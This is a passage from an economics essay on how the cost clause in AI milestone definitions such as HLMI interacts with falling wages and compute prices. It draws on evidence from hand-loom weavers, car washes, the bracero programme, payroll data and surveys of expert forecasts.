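A fixed wage stops one side of the comparison from moving, but machine cost can still rise. If everyone wants chips at once, a machine that used to be cheaper than the base-year wage may become more expensive than it. Trammell's definition rules this out by fixing what inputs cost as well as what people earn. This is the fixed-price reading. If *q* is the number of units of compute needed for an hour's work, *P* the price of a unit and *W* the wage, with a zero for the base year, the two readings are:

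fixed wage: *P* × *q* < *W*<sub>0</sub>

fixed wage and input prices: *P*<sub>0</sub> × *q* < *W*<sub>0</sub>.

Only *q* can change in the fixed-price version. Suppose clerks earn $30 an hour and compute costs $2 a unit in the base year. Machines then meet the clause once they need fewer than 15 units to replace an hour of a clerk's work, even if wages or compute prices later change. The table shows how a series of changes affects one machine.

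| Stage | Units needed | Current price of a unit | Cost at current price | Cost at base-year price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base year | 20 | $2 | $40 | $40 |
| Better software | 12 | $2 | $24 | $24 |
| Rush for chips | 12 | $4 | $48 | $24 |
| New chip factories | 12 | $1 | $12 | $24 |

Better software brings the machine's cost below $30 on both readings. If only the wage is fixed, the rush for chips then pushes the cost back above $30, and the milestone is undone until new factories bring the cost down again. At base-year prices, the cost stays at $24 throughout, so the milestone can't be undone unless people somehow lose the software. "Evidence on how wages and compute prices adjust" covers how often compute prices rise in practice.

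The fixed-price reading, for its part, can overlook real gains in efficiency. Suppose the software never improves, but compute falls to $1 a unit. The machine now costs $20, which is less than the fixed wage, but at base-year prices it still costs $40. If the price fell because factories made more of the same chips, $40 may be the right answer, since the machine uses as many resources as before. But if engineers designed a chip that does twice as much with the same silicon and electricity, machines have become more efficient, and the gain would not show up unless we counted silicon and electricity instead of units of compute. Trammell's example of an input is electricity, which suggests he had something like this in mind.

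Base-year prices also reflect that year's demand for compute. An employer could have replaced one clerk at $2 a unit of compute, but replacing every clerk in the world would have raised the price. Machines could therefore reach a fixed-price milestone when there is only enough compute for a demonstration.

Davidson handles this with two milestones. AI that can "readily perform" a task needs enough compute to run one copy, while AI that can "readily automate" it needs enough to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does the task. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also treat scale separately, giving a 46% chance to a massive expansion of chip and power production. To predict economic growth from a fixed-price milestone, forecasters need to pair it with a separate measure of scale like these.

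### Work that changes

A definition that fixes the wage more or less has to fix the list of work too, because nobody earned anything in the base year for jobs that did not yet exist. If the base year is old, machines can do most of the listed work without being generally intelligent. In 1800, most people worked on farms, and machines such as combine harvesters now do most of that work for less than a farm labourer earned then. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a summary of his report, Davidson suggests that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, using methods that come nowhere near automating all of them.

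This is a serious objection to a milestone that requires machines to do most of a fixed list, but it is much weaker against one that requires them to do all of it. The workers of 1800 included midwives, schoolteachers and ships' captains, and a machine that could replace all of them would be impressive in any century. Using 1800 wages would make the test even harder because people were far poorer then, and the machine would have to deliver babies for what a midwife earned at the time.

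In *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, Togelius (2024) objects to defining AGI as technology that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, traces this definition to OpenAI's 2018 charter. Togelius argues that once machines do the work, it becomes less valuable and people find something else to do. Nobody a thousand years ago could have predicted management consultants or rheumatologists. He calls it "preposterous" to claim that any technology would be better than people at work they invent in response to it.

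He also points out that what counts as valuable depends on the time and place. A language model sent back to the distant past could offer advice, but it could not milk cows or bring in the harvest, and a farming economy can support only a few advisers.

Togelius's first point is closely related to the problem of falling wages, because in both cases the target moves when machines reach it. Fixing the list of tasks keeps the target still, just as fixing the wage does. A fixed list does tie the milestone to a particular time and place, as he complains, but that seems acceptable. People alive now have good reason to care whether machines can do the work of their own economy, even if a medieval farmer would not.

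His claim about newly invented work relies on history that may not carry over to AI. People took the new jobs partly because the machines that had replaced them, such as threshing machines, couldn't learn those jobs. AI that learned new occupations as quickly as people do could take the new work as well. Open Philanthropy's definition covers this ability by requiring AI that can "quickly and affordably be trained" for nearly all valuable tasks. A definition could combine that requirement with a fixed wage, for example by comparing the cost of having AI do a new job with base-year pay for work that takes people equally long to learn.

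Davidson concedes that the economy has no fixed set of tasks and AI will help create new ones. Still, several forecasting exercises have used lists of current tasks. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from O\*NET, a database of the tasks that make up existing occupations. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) covers all the tasks people are "currently paid to do". It counts tasks instead of whole jobs, so AI could do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer.

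In the dialogue *AI Timelines*, Habryka asked three forecasters when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023, the year of the dialogue. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years, Ajeya Cotra's was 13 and Ege Erdil's was 40. They disagreed widely, but the shared list of jobs let them argue about AI without first agreeing on what people would do for a living in 2060.

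A list of today's tasks works best with a threshold close to 100%, because a collection of narrow machines would fail at the last few per cent. For forecasters who distrust any list, Cotra has proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone that doesn't depend on tasks or wages. Such AI could sustain itself and keep growing its own population if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate the idea. This milestone is much more demanding in some respects, since AI would have to run its own mines and chip factories, but it leaves out anything that only people want.

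### Jobs and pay

Employers choose between the machines and workers available now, so an old wage is a poor guide to who will lose their job. If the wage is fixed at $30, a $20 machine meets the cost clause even while clerks earning $18 keep their jobs. If clerks now earn $60, a $40 machine fails the clause but may still replace them.

A forecaster who wants to predict unemployment should therefore use the market wage. But automation can also lower the pay of workers who keep their jobs. The clerks kept theirs by taking a 40% pay cut, from $30 to $18, because a machine could do the work for $20. At $18 they are cheaper than the machine, so the milestone is no longer met if it is measured against the market wage, even though the machine caused the pay cut. It is still met against a fixed wage of $30.

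## Evidence on how wages and compute prices adjust

The market-wage and fixed-wage readings give noticeably different dates only if pay changes a lot compared with machine cost. Suppose machine cost halves every two years. A 5% fall in clerks' pay then delays the date when machines become cheaper than clerks by less than two months, while a 75% fall delays it by four years. British cotton weavers' pay once fell by roughly 75%. So far, the pay of American office workers who compete with AI doesn't seem to have fallen by even 5%.

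### Hand-loom weavers

In the 1780s, British spinning mills began to produce large quantities of cheap cotton yarn. Weavers still turned it into cloth by hand, so manufacturers competed for them and their pay rose. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, takes weavers' earnings from contemporary estimates and checks them against the price of cloth minus the cost of yarn and the manufacturer's costs. Around 1770, a weaver earned about 70% of a building labourer's wage. From 1793 to 1817, weavers earned on average about a third more than the labourer, which was 93% more than they would have earned at the earlier ratio.

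William Horrocks, an inventor in Stockport, patented the first commercially successful power loom in 1802. Allen's figures show how it spread.

| Year | Share of cloth woven by power | Power looms (thousands) | Hand-loom weavers (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1812 | 1% | 2.4 | 208 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14 | 240 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100 | 227 |
| 1835 | 71% | 109 | 188 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225 | 60 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400 | 10 |

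Hand weavers' pay collapsed in the 1820s and ended up at what Allen calls bare-bones subsistence. By the middle of the century, a building labourer earned three to four times as much as a hand weaver, whose pay had fallen by at least three quarters relative to the labourer's. Employment fell later than pay. Between 1820 and 1832, the number of power looms rose sevenfold, while the number of hand weavers fell by only 5%.

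Power looms probably don't explain the whole fall in pay. Hand weavers' pay began to fall soon after 1815, when power looms wove only about 5% of cotton cloth and the number of hand weavers was still growing, so some of the early pressure on pay must have come from competition among the weavers themselves.

Allen also estimates how much the weavers' high pay had helped the power loom compete. He uses printer's cloth, a standard cotton fabric that sold for about 300 pence a piece in the weavers' best years. Averaged over the day, Horrocks's loom sent the shuttle across the cloth 35 times a minute, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. But factories ran it for longer hours, and the women who operated it earned less than hand weavers. Another new machine stiffened the yarn in advance, which allowed one worker with an assistant to mind two looms. With that help, a power loom needed 33 passes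 a minute to match the price of hand-woven cloth.

If weavers had still earned 70% of a labourer's wage, hand-woven cloth would have cost 245 pence a piece. The power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to compete, and it didn't reach that speed until around 1820. Lower pay would have delayed the machine by about seventeen years, and perhaps much longer, because Allen doubts that anyone would have financed the extra development.

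By his figures, machine weaving also got cheaper quickly. Yarn accounted for about 189 pence of both prices, so everything else came to about 111 pence at the higher price and 56 at the lower one. A power loom that could match the higher price in 1803 and the lower one around 1820 had halved the cost of turning yarn into cloth. Hand weavers could compete by taking a large pay cut, and for a while many did. But power looms reached about 100 passes a minute by 1836 and 200 by 1860, and by then weavers' pay could not fall much further.

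Historians disagree about when power looms became cheaper than hand weavers at the wages weavers actually received. Allen reports that Nick von Tunzelmann found hand weaving of one cotton fabric still competitive in the mid-1830s. John Lyons, whose data Allen relies on, objected that von Tunzelmann had assumed one power loom per worker instead of two. If an assumption like this can shift the date by a decade, forecasters shouldn't expect to recognise the moment when AI meets a milestone's "cheaper than human workers" condition.

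Low pay also kept power looms out of the Irish linen industry. A cotton power loom could weave linen with minor changes, yet Ulster's manufacturers still used hand weavers in the 1840s, when most cotton hand weavers in Britain had lost their work. An Irish weaver cost about a shilling a day, so a power loom saved little or no money. Then famine and emigration reduced the workforce, wages rose in the 1850s, and manufacturers started to install power looms. Allen treats this as a natural experiment because Ulster had access to the same equipment and information as Britain. He notes another historian's objection that adoption was slow even after wages rose because the looms still needed technical adjustments.

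### Hand car washes

In Britain, hand car washes took work back from machines that businesses had already installed. The Conversation's *The return of the hand car wash and the UK’s productivity puzzle* describes expensive machines standing idle at petrol stations while drivers queue for a hand wash. It attributes this to cheap labour, since hand car wash workers tend to earn the minimum wage or less.

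Professor Ian Clark described pay at 45 hand car washes in two East Midlands cities to MPs in the Environmental Audit Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). He and Trevor Colling had studied the car washes for *Work in Britain's Informal Economy* (2018). None paid the minimum wage. Workers received roughly £5.50 an hour, about 15% less than the legal £6.50. A minimum wage makes machines more competitive with workers only if the government enforces it.

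Besides saving on wages, many hand car washes avoided value-added tax (VAT), and many lacked the drains that a compliant business needs. If two firms charge £6 for a wash and only one pays VAT at 20%, the one that pays keeps £5 and the other keeps £6. Some of the cost advantage came from breaking the rules and would have existed at any wage.

The figures for how many automatic car washes disappeared are hard to reconcile. According to Green Flag's *Automatic car washes dying out as the hand car wash cleans up*, the Petrol Retailers Association counted 9,000 automatic washes on forecourts in 2000 and 4,200 about fifteen years later. PetrolPlaza's *UK* gives a loss of just over 1,100 in the decade to 2016. If both are right, more than 3,000 machines had gone by about 2006. Yet the Car Wash Association links the growth of hand washing to immigration from eastern Europe in the mid-2000s, which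 would be too late to explain most of that loss. The trade magazine Forecourt Trader has published a count of 7,000 mechanical washes, which may include sites away from petrol stations.

The number of hand car washes is also uncertain. MPs quoted an estimate of 10,000 to 20,000, but according to written evidence to the UK Parliament, there was no robust number to check it against. There were 12,000 employee jobs in vehicle cleaning in April 2017, according to the same evidence. That is about one per site, so most car washers were probably self-employed or off the books. Estimates of the share of washes done by hand range from about 70% to 80%. The shift to hand washing is well established, but its size and timing remain unclear.

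The shift from automatic to hand car washing may also have reversed. Forecourt Trader's *FOCUS ON CAR WASH & VALETING* reports a trade association's estimate that hand car washes have fallen from possibly 20,000 before the pandemic to 5,000 or 6,000, and says automatic washing is making a comeback. A cost-based milestone for car washing could therefore have been met, undone and met again, so forecasters have good reason to say whether they mean the first time a milestone is met or the point after which it stays met.

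Car-wash machines became uncompetitive because pay fell. Pay fell because new workers arrived and the authorities rarely enforced the rules, not because of the machines. The case therefore shows that cheap labour can reverse automation, but it is not evidence that automation makes labour cheap. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, where automation itself lowers the wage, people don't regain tasks they have already lost.

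### The end of the bracero programme

If cheap labour discourages employers from adopting machines, a labour shortage should encourage them to do so. Economists have tested this with the bracero programme, which brought almost half a million Mexican seasonal workers a year to American farms. The US government ended the programme on 31 December 1964, hoping to raise pay for American farm workers.

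Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared farm wages across states that had relied on the bracero programme to different degrees. For a state where braceros made up 30% of seasonal farm workers, their model predicts that losing them would raise farm wages by about 12% if equipment, technology and crops stayed the same, and by about 3% if farmers could buy more of the equipment they already used. The data were inconsistent with both predictions. Wages in the states that lost the most braceros grew no faster than elsewhere, and domestic workers didn't gain jobs there either.

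Farmers turned to machines instead, where suitable ones existed. Tomato harvesters had been on sale since the late 1950s and roughly doubled the amount a worker could harvest, but few growers used them until the programme ended, when Californian growers adopted them rapidly. Growers in Ohio, which the change did not affect, did not. Crops such as asparagus, strawberries and lettuce had no comparable machine. Clemens and colleagues tracked six crops in this group, and production of five fell substantially and lastingly relative to less affected states.

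They argue that pay can't rise far while growers use both methods. If hand pickers became more expensive, more growers would buy harvesters, and demand for pickers would fall until the wage returned to its old level. This supports Restrepo's claim that the cost of replacing a worker puts a ceiling on the wage. It also means that a forecaster watching only wages would have seen no change in California while machines replaced hand pickers in the tomato harvest.

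Growers could adopt harvesters quickly because the machines already existed. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, asks whether scarce labour also leads to new inventions. He assigned 2,563 patents for harvesting and mowing equipment, filed between 1948 and 1985, to 16 crops by searching their text for crop names. Foreign workers' share of seasonal labour in 1964 ranged from 2% for tobacco to 55% for lettuce. For each additional percentage point in that share, a crop had 3.3% more patents per year after 1965. Weighting the patents by citations from later patents reduces the effect to 2.3%. The effect lasted at least fifteen years.

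Inventors responded so quickly that San thinks some machines were already close to ready, and the expected labour shortage prompted people to finish or patent them. The later patents are better evidence of new invention. Patenting barely changed for crops that had used few foreign workers, so inventors don't seem to have simply switched from crops like tobacco to crops like lettuce, though they may have neglected other kinds of machinery.

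San concludes that if plentiful labour discourages labour-saving inventions, AI that puts people out of work will discourage the development of more AI. This is the self-correcting mechanism in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, and San's data on inventors provide evidence for it. But his data cover a shortage of workers rather than a surplus, and a surplus can't remove machines that already exist. Low pay for lettuce pickers would also discourage the inventor of a lettuce harvester more than it would discourage a developer of general-purpose AI, because the harvester does only one job.

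### Jobs and pay since ChatGPT

For AI, the most detailed evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payroll for American employers. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. The paper divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could help with or take over.

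They find no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. In July 2025 the gap was 15%. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs, and is largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate work.

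Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the adjustment has come through employment rather than base pay. For the weavers, by contrast, pay collapsed first and jobs disappeared a decade or more later. The difference may be due to how employers pay people. Manufacturers paid weavers by the piece, so they could offer less for the next piece of cloth. An American firm that cuts analysts' salaries risks losing those it wants to keep, so it may prefer to hire fewer new ones.

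If so, freelancers should resemble the weavers more closely, because they agree a new price for each job. The ADP study can't test this, since it includes only full-time payroll workers. It also leaves out some of the pay that employers can cut most easily. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain in their summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that base pay excludes bonuses, equity and other variable pay.

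Base pay may also look steady because people who never got hired have no pay to record. Suppose a firm used to hire ten graduates at $30 an hour and now hires eight at the same rate. The other two might have accepted $25, but the firm never offered it. If AI does the same work for $27 an hour, it costs less than the going wage but more than those two might have accepted. When pay is rigid, AI can therefore meet a cost clause under the market-wage reading even though some people would work for less than the AI costs.

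Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the employment gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But it has kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms. For the question of falling wages, the result on pay matters more than the cause of the gap. Even if AI caused the gap, employers responded without cutting base pay, and if it didn't, there is even less reason to think AI has lowered pay so far.

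### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI developer Anthropic's research institute, models what might happen next, based on assumptions about how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it. Korinek and colleagues say the results are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them.

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers include managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff, and AI can take over some of their tasks. Everyone else, such as builders and electricians, is not directly exposed to AI. Displaced cognitive workers look for jobs in the second group but may take a long time to find them.

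In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is then 32% higher than it would be without AI, cognitive wages are 11.5% lower, and wages in other occupations are 34% higher. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In the modest scenario, AI hardly changes wages in either group.

Suppose a clerk and an electrician would both have earned $30 an hour without AI. In the extreme scenario, the clerk earns $26.55 and the electrician $40.20. If machine cost halves every two years, these wage changes mean that machines undercut the clerk about four months later and the electrician about ten months earlier, provided robots can do the electrician's work by then. HLMI covers every task, so the electrician's higher pay could easily matter more than the clerk's lower pay. However, the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and stops at 2030.

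How much of the damage falls on pay rather than jobs depends on how readily firms are assumed to cut wages. If firms are slow to cut them, pay for cognitive work falls less and unemployment rises more. The ADP results look more like this case. But Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations as mixed, and a fall in pay would probably show up there first.

Machines can also become more expensive in the model. AI raises demand for capital, and the economy can't build enough of it at once, so by 2030 owners of capital earn a higher return. However, the model has only one kind of capital, which includes AI chips, lorries and office buildings, so it can't show how much of the increase would fall on compute.

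### The price of compute and the price of AI work

The rental price of a chip can rise while the price of the work it does falls, because better software needs less computing to do the same work.

Davidson warned that a rush for AI chips could push their price back up, and strong demand has raised rental prices at least once. In June 2025, Amazon cut the price of some of its cloud machines with Nvidia chips by up to 45%. In January 2026, it raised the price of reserving a machine with eight H200 chips by 15% in most regions, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour, or from about $4.33 to $4.98 per chip. Amazon says these reservation prices vary with supply and demand.

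Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, had been falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test. Even at the slowest of these rates, about three weeks of progress would offset a 15% rise in chip rents.

These price falls apply to things AI can already do. A new ability often first appears in an expensive model, and an AI agent that works on a project for hours uses far more computing than one that answers an exam question. The cost of completing a task is therefore a better measure for a cost clause. In METR's 2025 study of AI agents on software tasks, most successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would be paid for the same work. That comparison leaves out failed attempts and the time people spend checking the results, both of which can be expensive. Still, if a programmer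 earns $60 an hour and AI does the same work for $6, the programmer would have to take a 90% pay cut to match it.

The cost gap is so wide partly because these are tasks AI succeeds at. In the six-task example, falling wages changed the result only for tasks where people and machines already cost about the same. Where machines cost a tenth as much, no plausible pay cut would make people cheaper. If AI tends to be either incapable of a task or far cheaper than people at it, few tasks will ever be close enough in cost for falling wages to change the result.

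### How long a pay cut can hold machines off

A single pay cut delays the point at which machines become cheaper than workers by the time it takes the machines' cost to fall by the same proportion. The table shows this delay for three pay cuts at three rates of progress. The first cut is the one cognitive workers take in Anthropic's extreme scenario. The second takes weavers' pay from its level in their best years back to 70% of a labourer's wage, and the third is roughly what weavers eventually lost relative to labourers.

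| Pay cut | Cost halves every 17 years (early power looms) | Cost halves every 2 years | Cost falls ninefold a year (slow end for AI benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 3 years | 4 months | 3 weeks |
| 48% | 16 years | 1.9 years | 4 months |
| 75% | 34 years | 4 years | 8 months |

Weavers kept competing with the power loom for a generation mainly because it improved slowly. The same pay cut would keep workers competitive for only a few more months against a technology whose cost falls ninefold a year. The right-hand column probably overstates the speed for whole jobs, though, because a benchmark tests much less than a job involves. Robots for physical work may improve more slowly than software, so a pay cut for plumbers could delay the milestone longer than one for programmers.

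Falling pay keeps postponing a milestone only if it falls as fast as the cost of machines, as it would in Restrepo's three-task example. Weavers' pay came closest to this, until it reached subsistence and they left the trade. Base pay in the ADP data has not fallen at all with the price of AI. But that data comes from a period when AI had taken over only a small part of most people's work, while Restrepo's result describes an economy in which compute can do everything.

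All of this evidence also comes from economies in which people could look for other kinds of work. Building labourers' pay kept rising while weavers' pay collapsed, and displaced farm workers could look for jobs in towns. If machines could do every job, wages could fall much further than in any of these cases. However, falling wages in one trade are weak evidence about wages as a whole, which rose in Britain from about the 1840s while power looms were replacing the last hand weavers.

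The evidence mostly suggests that falling wages will not push the milestone further away in the next few years. Employers have hired fewer young people instead of paying them less, and the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than wages normally do. Falling wages are more likely to delay the milestone where machines improve slowly, low-paid workers have few alternatives, or a chip shortage lasts for years. Ulster's linen weavers kept their work under the first two conditions, earning a shilling a day.

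## Which milestones imply which, and what that means for forecasts

Falling wages may not matter much over the next few years, but many forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) run to the middle of the century or later. Over that longer period, falling wages might keep people cheaper than machines at some work long after machines can do all of it. Anyone who uses a forecast of one milestone to predict the other needs to know what one implies about the other.

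One inference always is. HLMI entails the capability milestone for the same tasks, so its probability by any date can be no higher. A forecaster who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 has to give the capability milestone at least 50% by then. In symbols, for any year *t*,

P(HLMI by *t*) = P(capability by *t*) × P(HLMI by *t*, given capability by *t*).

If capability has a 70% chance and the second factor is 60%, HLMI has a 42% chance. The second factor can change the median date a lot. If it stays at 60% every year, HLMI reaches a 50% chance only when capability reaches 83%. If it stays below 50%, HLMI never reaches a 50% chance and so has no median date.

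The rule applies only to forecasts made on the same assumptions. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" when forecasting HLMI. Their HLMI date could therefore be earlier than another survey's capability date without contradicting it, if that survey let respondents allow for wars and pandemics.

Capability doesn't entail HLMI. Suppose machines could do any job but needed 1,000 units of compute to replace an hour of a person's time. At $2 a unit, an hour's work would cost $2,000 by machine, compared with $30 for a person. The capability milestone would have arrived without HLMI, even though wages hadn't fallen. The usual reply is that machines will keep getting cheaper until they undercut people. Falling wages undermine this reply because they lower the price machines have to beat.

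### Five readings of the cost clause

The table lists five ways to read "more cheaply than human workers". For each, it gives a premise under which capability would be enough to reach the cost-based milestone, and shows whether the milestone could later be undone.

| Machines must cost | Extra premise | Can the milestone be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Less than the market wage | Machine cost falls, and pay falls more slowly or stops at a level machine cost gets below | Yes, if pay falls or compute prices rise |
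| No more than the market wage | Employers use machines for at least part of every task | Yes, if employers go back to using only people for some task |
| Less than the reservation wage | Machine cost falls below the lowest wage that enough people will accept | Yes, if compute prices rise or people accept less |
| Less than a base-year wage, at current compute prices | Machine cost falls below that wage | Yes, if compute prices rise |
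| Less than a base-year wage, at base-year compute prices | Machines come to need little enough compute | Only if people lose the technology |

If $30 and $2 are also the base-year prices and people will work for $12, the $2,000 machine doesn't meet the milestone under any of the five readings. So AI being capable of the work doesn't by itself imply that the milestone has been met, whichever reading is used.

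The second reading's premise holds because employers won't normally pay for a machine when a person would do the same work for less. So if they use machines for part of every task, machines can't be more expensive than people at any task. In Restrepo's model, employers use machines for part of every bottleneck task, but not necessarily for part of every supplementary task.

The three readings that use current wages can be ordered from strictest to loosest. A machine that costs less than people's reservation wage also costs less than any wage they actually earn, and a machine that costs less than the market wage also costs no more than it. A consistent forecaster therefore gives the reservation-wage reading the lowest probability and "no more than the market wage" the highest. The base-year readings have no fixed place in this order, because pay and compute prices can each rise or fall.

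If a milestone's definition fixes the human wage, forecasters only have to predict the machine's cost. Capability alone still isn't enough to reach the milestone. For the milestone to be permanent once reached, the definition must also fix compute prices, the list of tasks and the standard of quality.

### First arrival

Most surveys ask when a milestone will first be reached, and later events can't change that date. For example, when British drivers went back to hand car washes, they didn't change the year automatic washes first became cheaper.

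By contrast, a fall in pay before the milestone arrives lowers the wage that machines have to beat. The table shows the last task that machines learn to do in an invented economy, on the assumption that this task determines when each milestone arrives. Machines have taken over much of the other work, so displaced workers compete for this task and its pay falls, though nobody will do it for less than $12 an hour.

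| Year | Units of compute per hour of work | Price of a unit | Machine cost | Wage | Machine cost at year-0 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Machines can't do it | $2.00 | – | $30.00 | – |
| 5 | 40 | $2.00 | $80.00 | $24.00 | $80.00 |
| 10 | 14 | $2.50 | $35.00 | $20.00 | $28.00 |
| 15 | 14 | $1.25 | $17.50 | $17.50 | $28.00 |
| 20 | 14 | $0.75 | $10.50 | Nobody works | $28.00 |
| 25 | 14 | $1.50 | $21.00 | $21.00 | $28.00 |

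Different milestone definitions give dates up to fifteen years apart for the same machines. The capability milestone arrives in year 5. At year-0 prices, machines undercut the year-0 wage of $30 in year 10. At current compute prices, they undercut that wage in year 15, which is also when they first cost no more than people. They become strictly cheaper than people only in year 20, when they cost less than $12, the lowest wage people will accept.

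If pay had stayed at $30, machines would have been strictly cheaper by year 15, so falling pay delayed that milestone by five years. If people had been willing to work for any wage, they could have kept matching the machines' cost, and machines might never have become strictly cheaper. By year 25, more expensive compute has brought people back into work at $21, the same as the machine costs. Machines are no longer strictly cheaper, but the milestone was still first reached in year 20.

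HLMI also requires machines to be cheaper at every task at the same time. Suppose machines undercut clerks in 2030, at $20 against $30, and carers in 2036, at $25 against $28. If clerks' pay has dropped to $18 by 2036 and machines still cost $20 for that work, machines have been cheaper at each job, but never at both at once. A forecaster who ticks off each job when machines first undercut it would say HLMI arrived in 2036, but under the survey's definition it would not have arrived.

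Surveys can also hide the possibility that a milestone never arrives. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each respondent's answers, and the curve must eventually reach 100%. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an essay by a former AI Impacts employee, warns that this amounts to assuming everyone thinks the milestone will arrive. The assumption is especially doubtful for HLMI on the market-wage reading, since wages could keep matching machine cost indefinitely. Half of the respondents also had to name the year by which HLMI would be 90% likely. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance it would never happen could not have answered truthfully.

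### The gap between HLMI and FAOL

The survey's results for HLMI and full automation of labour (FAOL) don't fit the probability rule. HLMI should more or less entail FAOL, so FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any date. But the 50% date for FAOL was 77 years later than the one for HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023.

The gap is much smaller for early arrival. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. Individual respondents may have been consistent, because different people answered the two questions (1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL). But the survey assigned people to questions at random, so the two groups probably held similar views about AI.

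Falling wages can't by themselves explain why respondents put FAOL later than HLMI, because both definitions have the same cost clause. If anything, falling wages should delay HLMI more. In the three-task example, HLMI hadn't arrived because machines only matched the clerks' $20 wage at disputes. But machines cost $8 for invoices and $12 for customers, so if a clerk's job divides each hour equally among the three tasks, machines can do the whole job for $13.33 an hour and already meet FAOL's cost clause for clerks.

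Wages could still play a part if some respondents took FAOL to require actual adoption. On that reading, according to the essay on the two milestones, machines could do any job better and more cheaply for more than fifty years while employers went on hiring people. Pay cuts could help people keep their jobs for that long. But machines would then be cheaper than people only at the old wages, so this explanation also requires that respondents compared the cost of machines with an old wage.

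According to the essay, the gap most likely comes from what people imagine a "task" to be. Respondents in the HLMI group had first considered four tasks from a list of 39, which included folding laundry and playing Angry Birds. The FAOL group had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. The essay reports that respondents expected surgeons and AI researchers to become automatable later than any task on the list. If people took "every task" to mean more things like folding laundry, they would give an earlier date. Researchers could test this by checking whether respondents who happened to get harder tasks gave later dates for HLMI. This explanation seems more likely than one based on wages, since it doesn't require respondents to have thought about economics.

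*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the survey's 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL but uses an earlier expert survey's definition of HLMI, which covered only most professions and had no cost clause. Readers could easily conclude that FAOL comes later because it covers more jobs and requires machines to be cheaper. Even the abstract by Grace and colleagues leaves out cost, describing HLMI as machines "outperforming humans in every possible task." People who quote 2047 as the date when machines will be able to do everything are probably quoting too late a date, because respondents who took the cost clause seriously should have expected capability by then or earlier.

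The survey is also too imprecise to show how respondents think wages will change. The 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away when respondents were asked for the year by which it would have a given probability, but 34 years away when they were asked for its probability by a given year. If machine cost halves every two years, even a 75% fall in pay delays a milestone by only four years. A four-year difference would be hard to find in answers that shift by 17 years depending on the format of the question.

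### Comparing forecasts with different cost clauses

FutureSearch's chart applies one definition to forecasters who may have used others, but it is still good evidence of how individual forecasts have changed. Everyone on it who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. Differences between forecasters' definitions don't affect that result, as long as each forecaster kept the same definition.

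Comparing one forecaster with another is riskier. If one expects machines to be capable in 2030 and another expects them to be capable and cheaper than people in 2034, the two may agree completely, since both might think capable machines will take four years to become cheaper than people. A forecaster's capability date is the earliest date they could consistently give for the cost-based milestone, but it doesn't show when they expect that milestone.

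The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the problem of milestones that never arrive by asking its expert panel separately whether AGI will arrive before 2100 and, if so, when. The panel's median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2047 date for HLMI. The median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving, so the chance by 2050 is about 40%. The experts also gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065 on the same condition, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are rough, because the median answers to the two questions needn't come from the same people. The later date also doesn't show that the panel is more pessimistic, because the definitions differ. The panel's definition of AGI has a looser cost limit than HLMI, but it requires the system to be on sale and most panellists to agree that it qualifies.

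### The economists' survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) summarises a survey of 69 economists and several other groups, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 47% chance that AI in 2030 would best match a "moderate" scenario and a 14% chance that it would best match a "rapid" one. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks, and robots do nearly all household and factory work faster than people.

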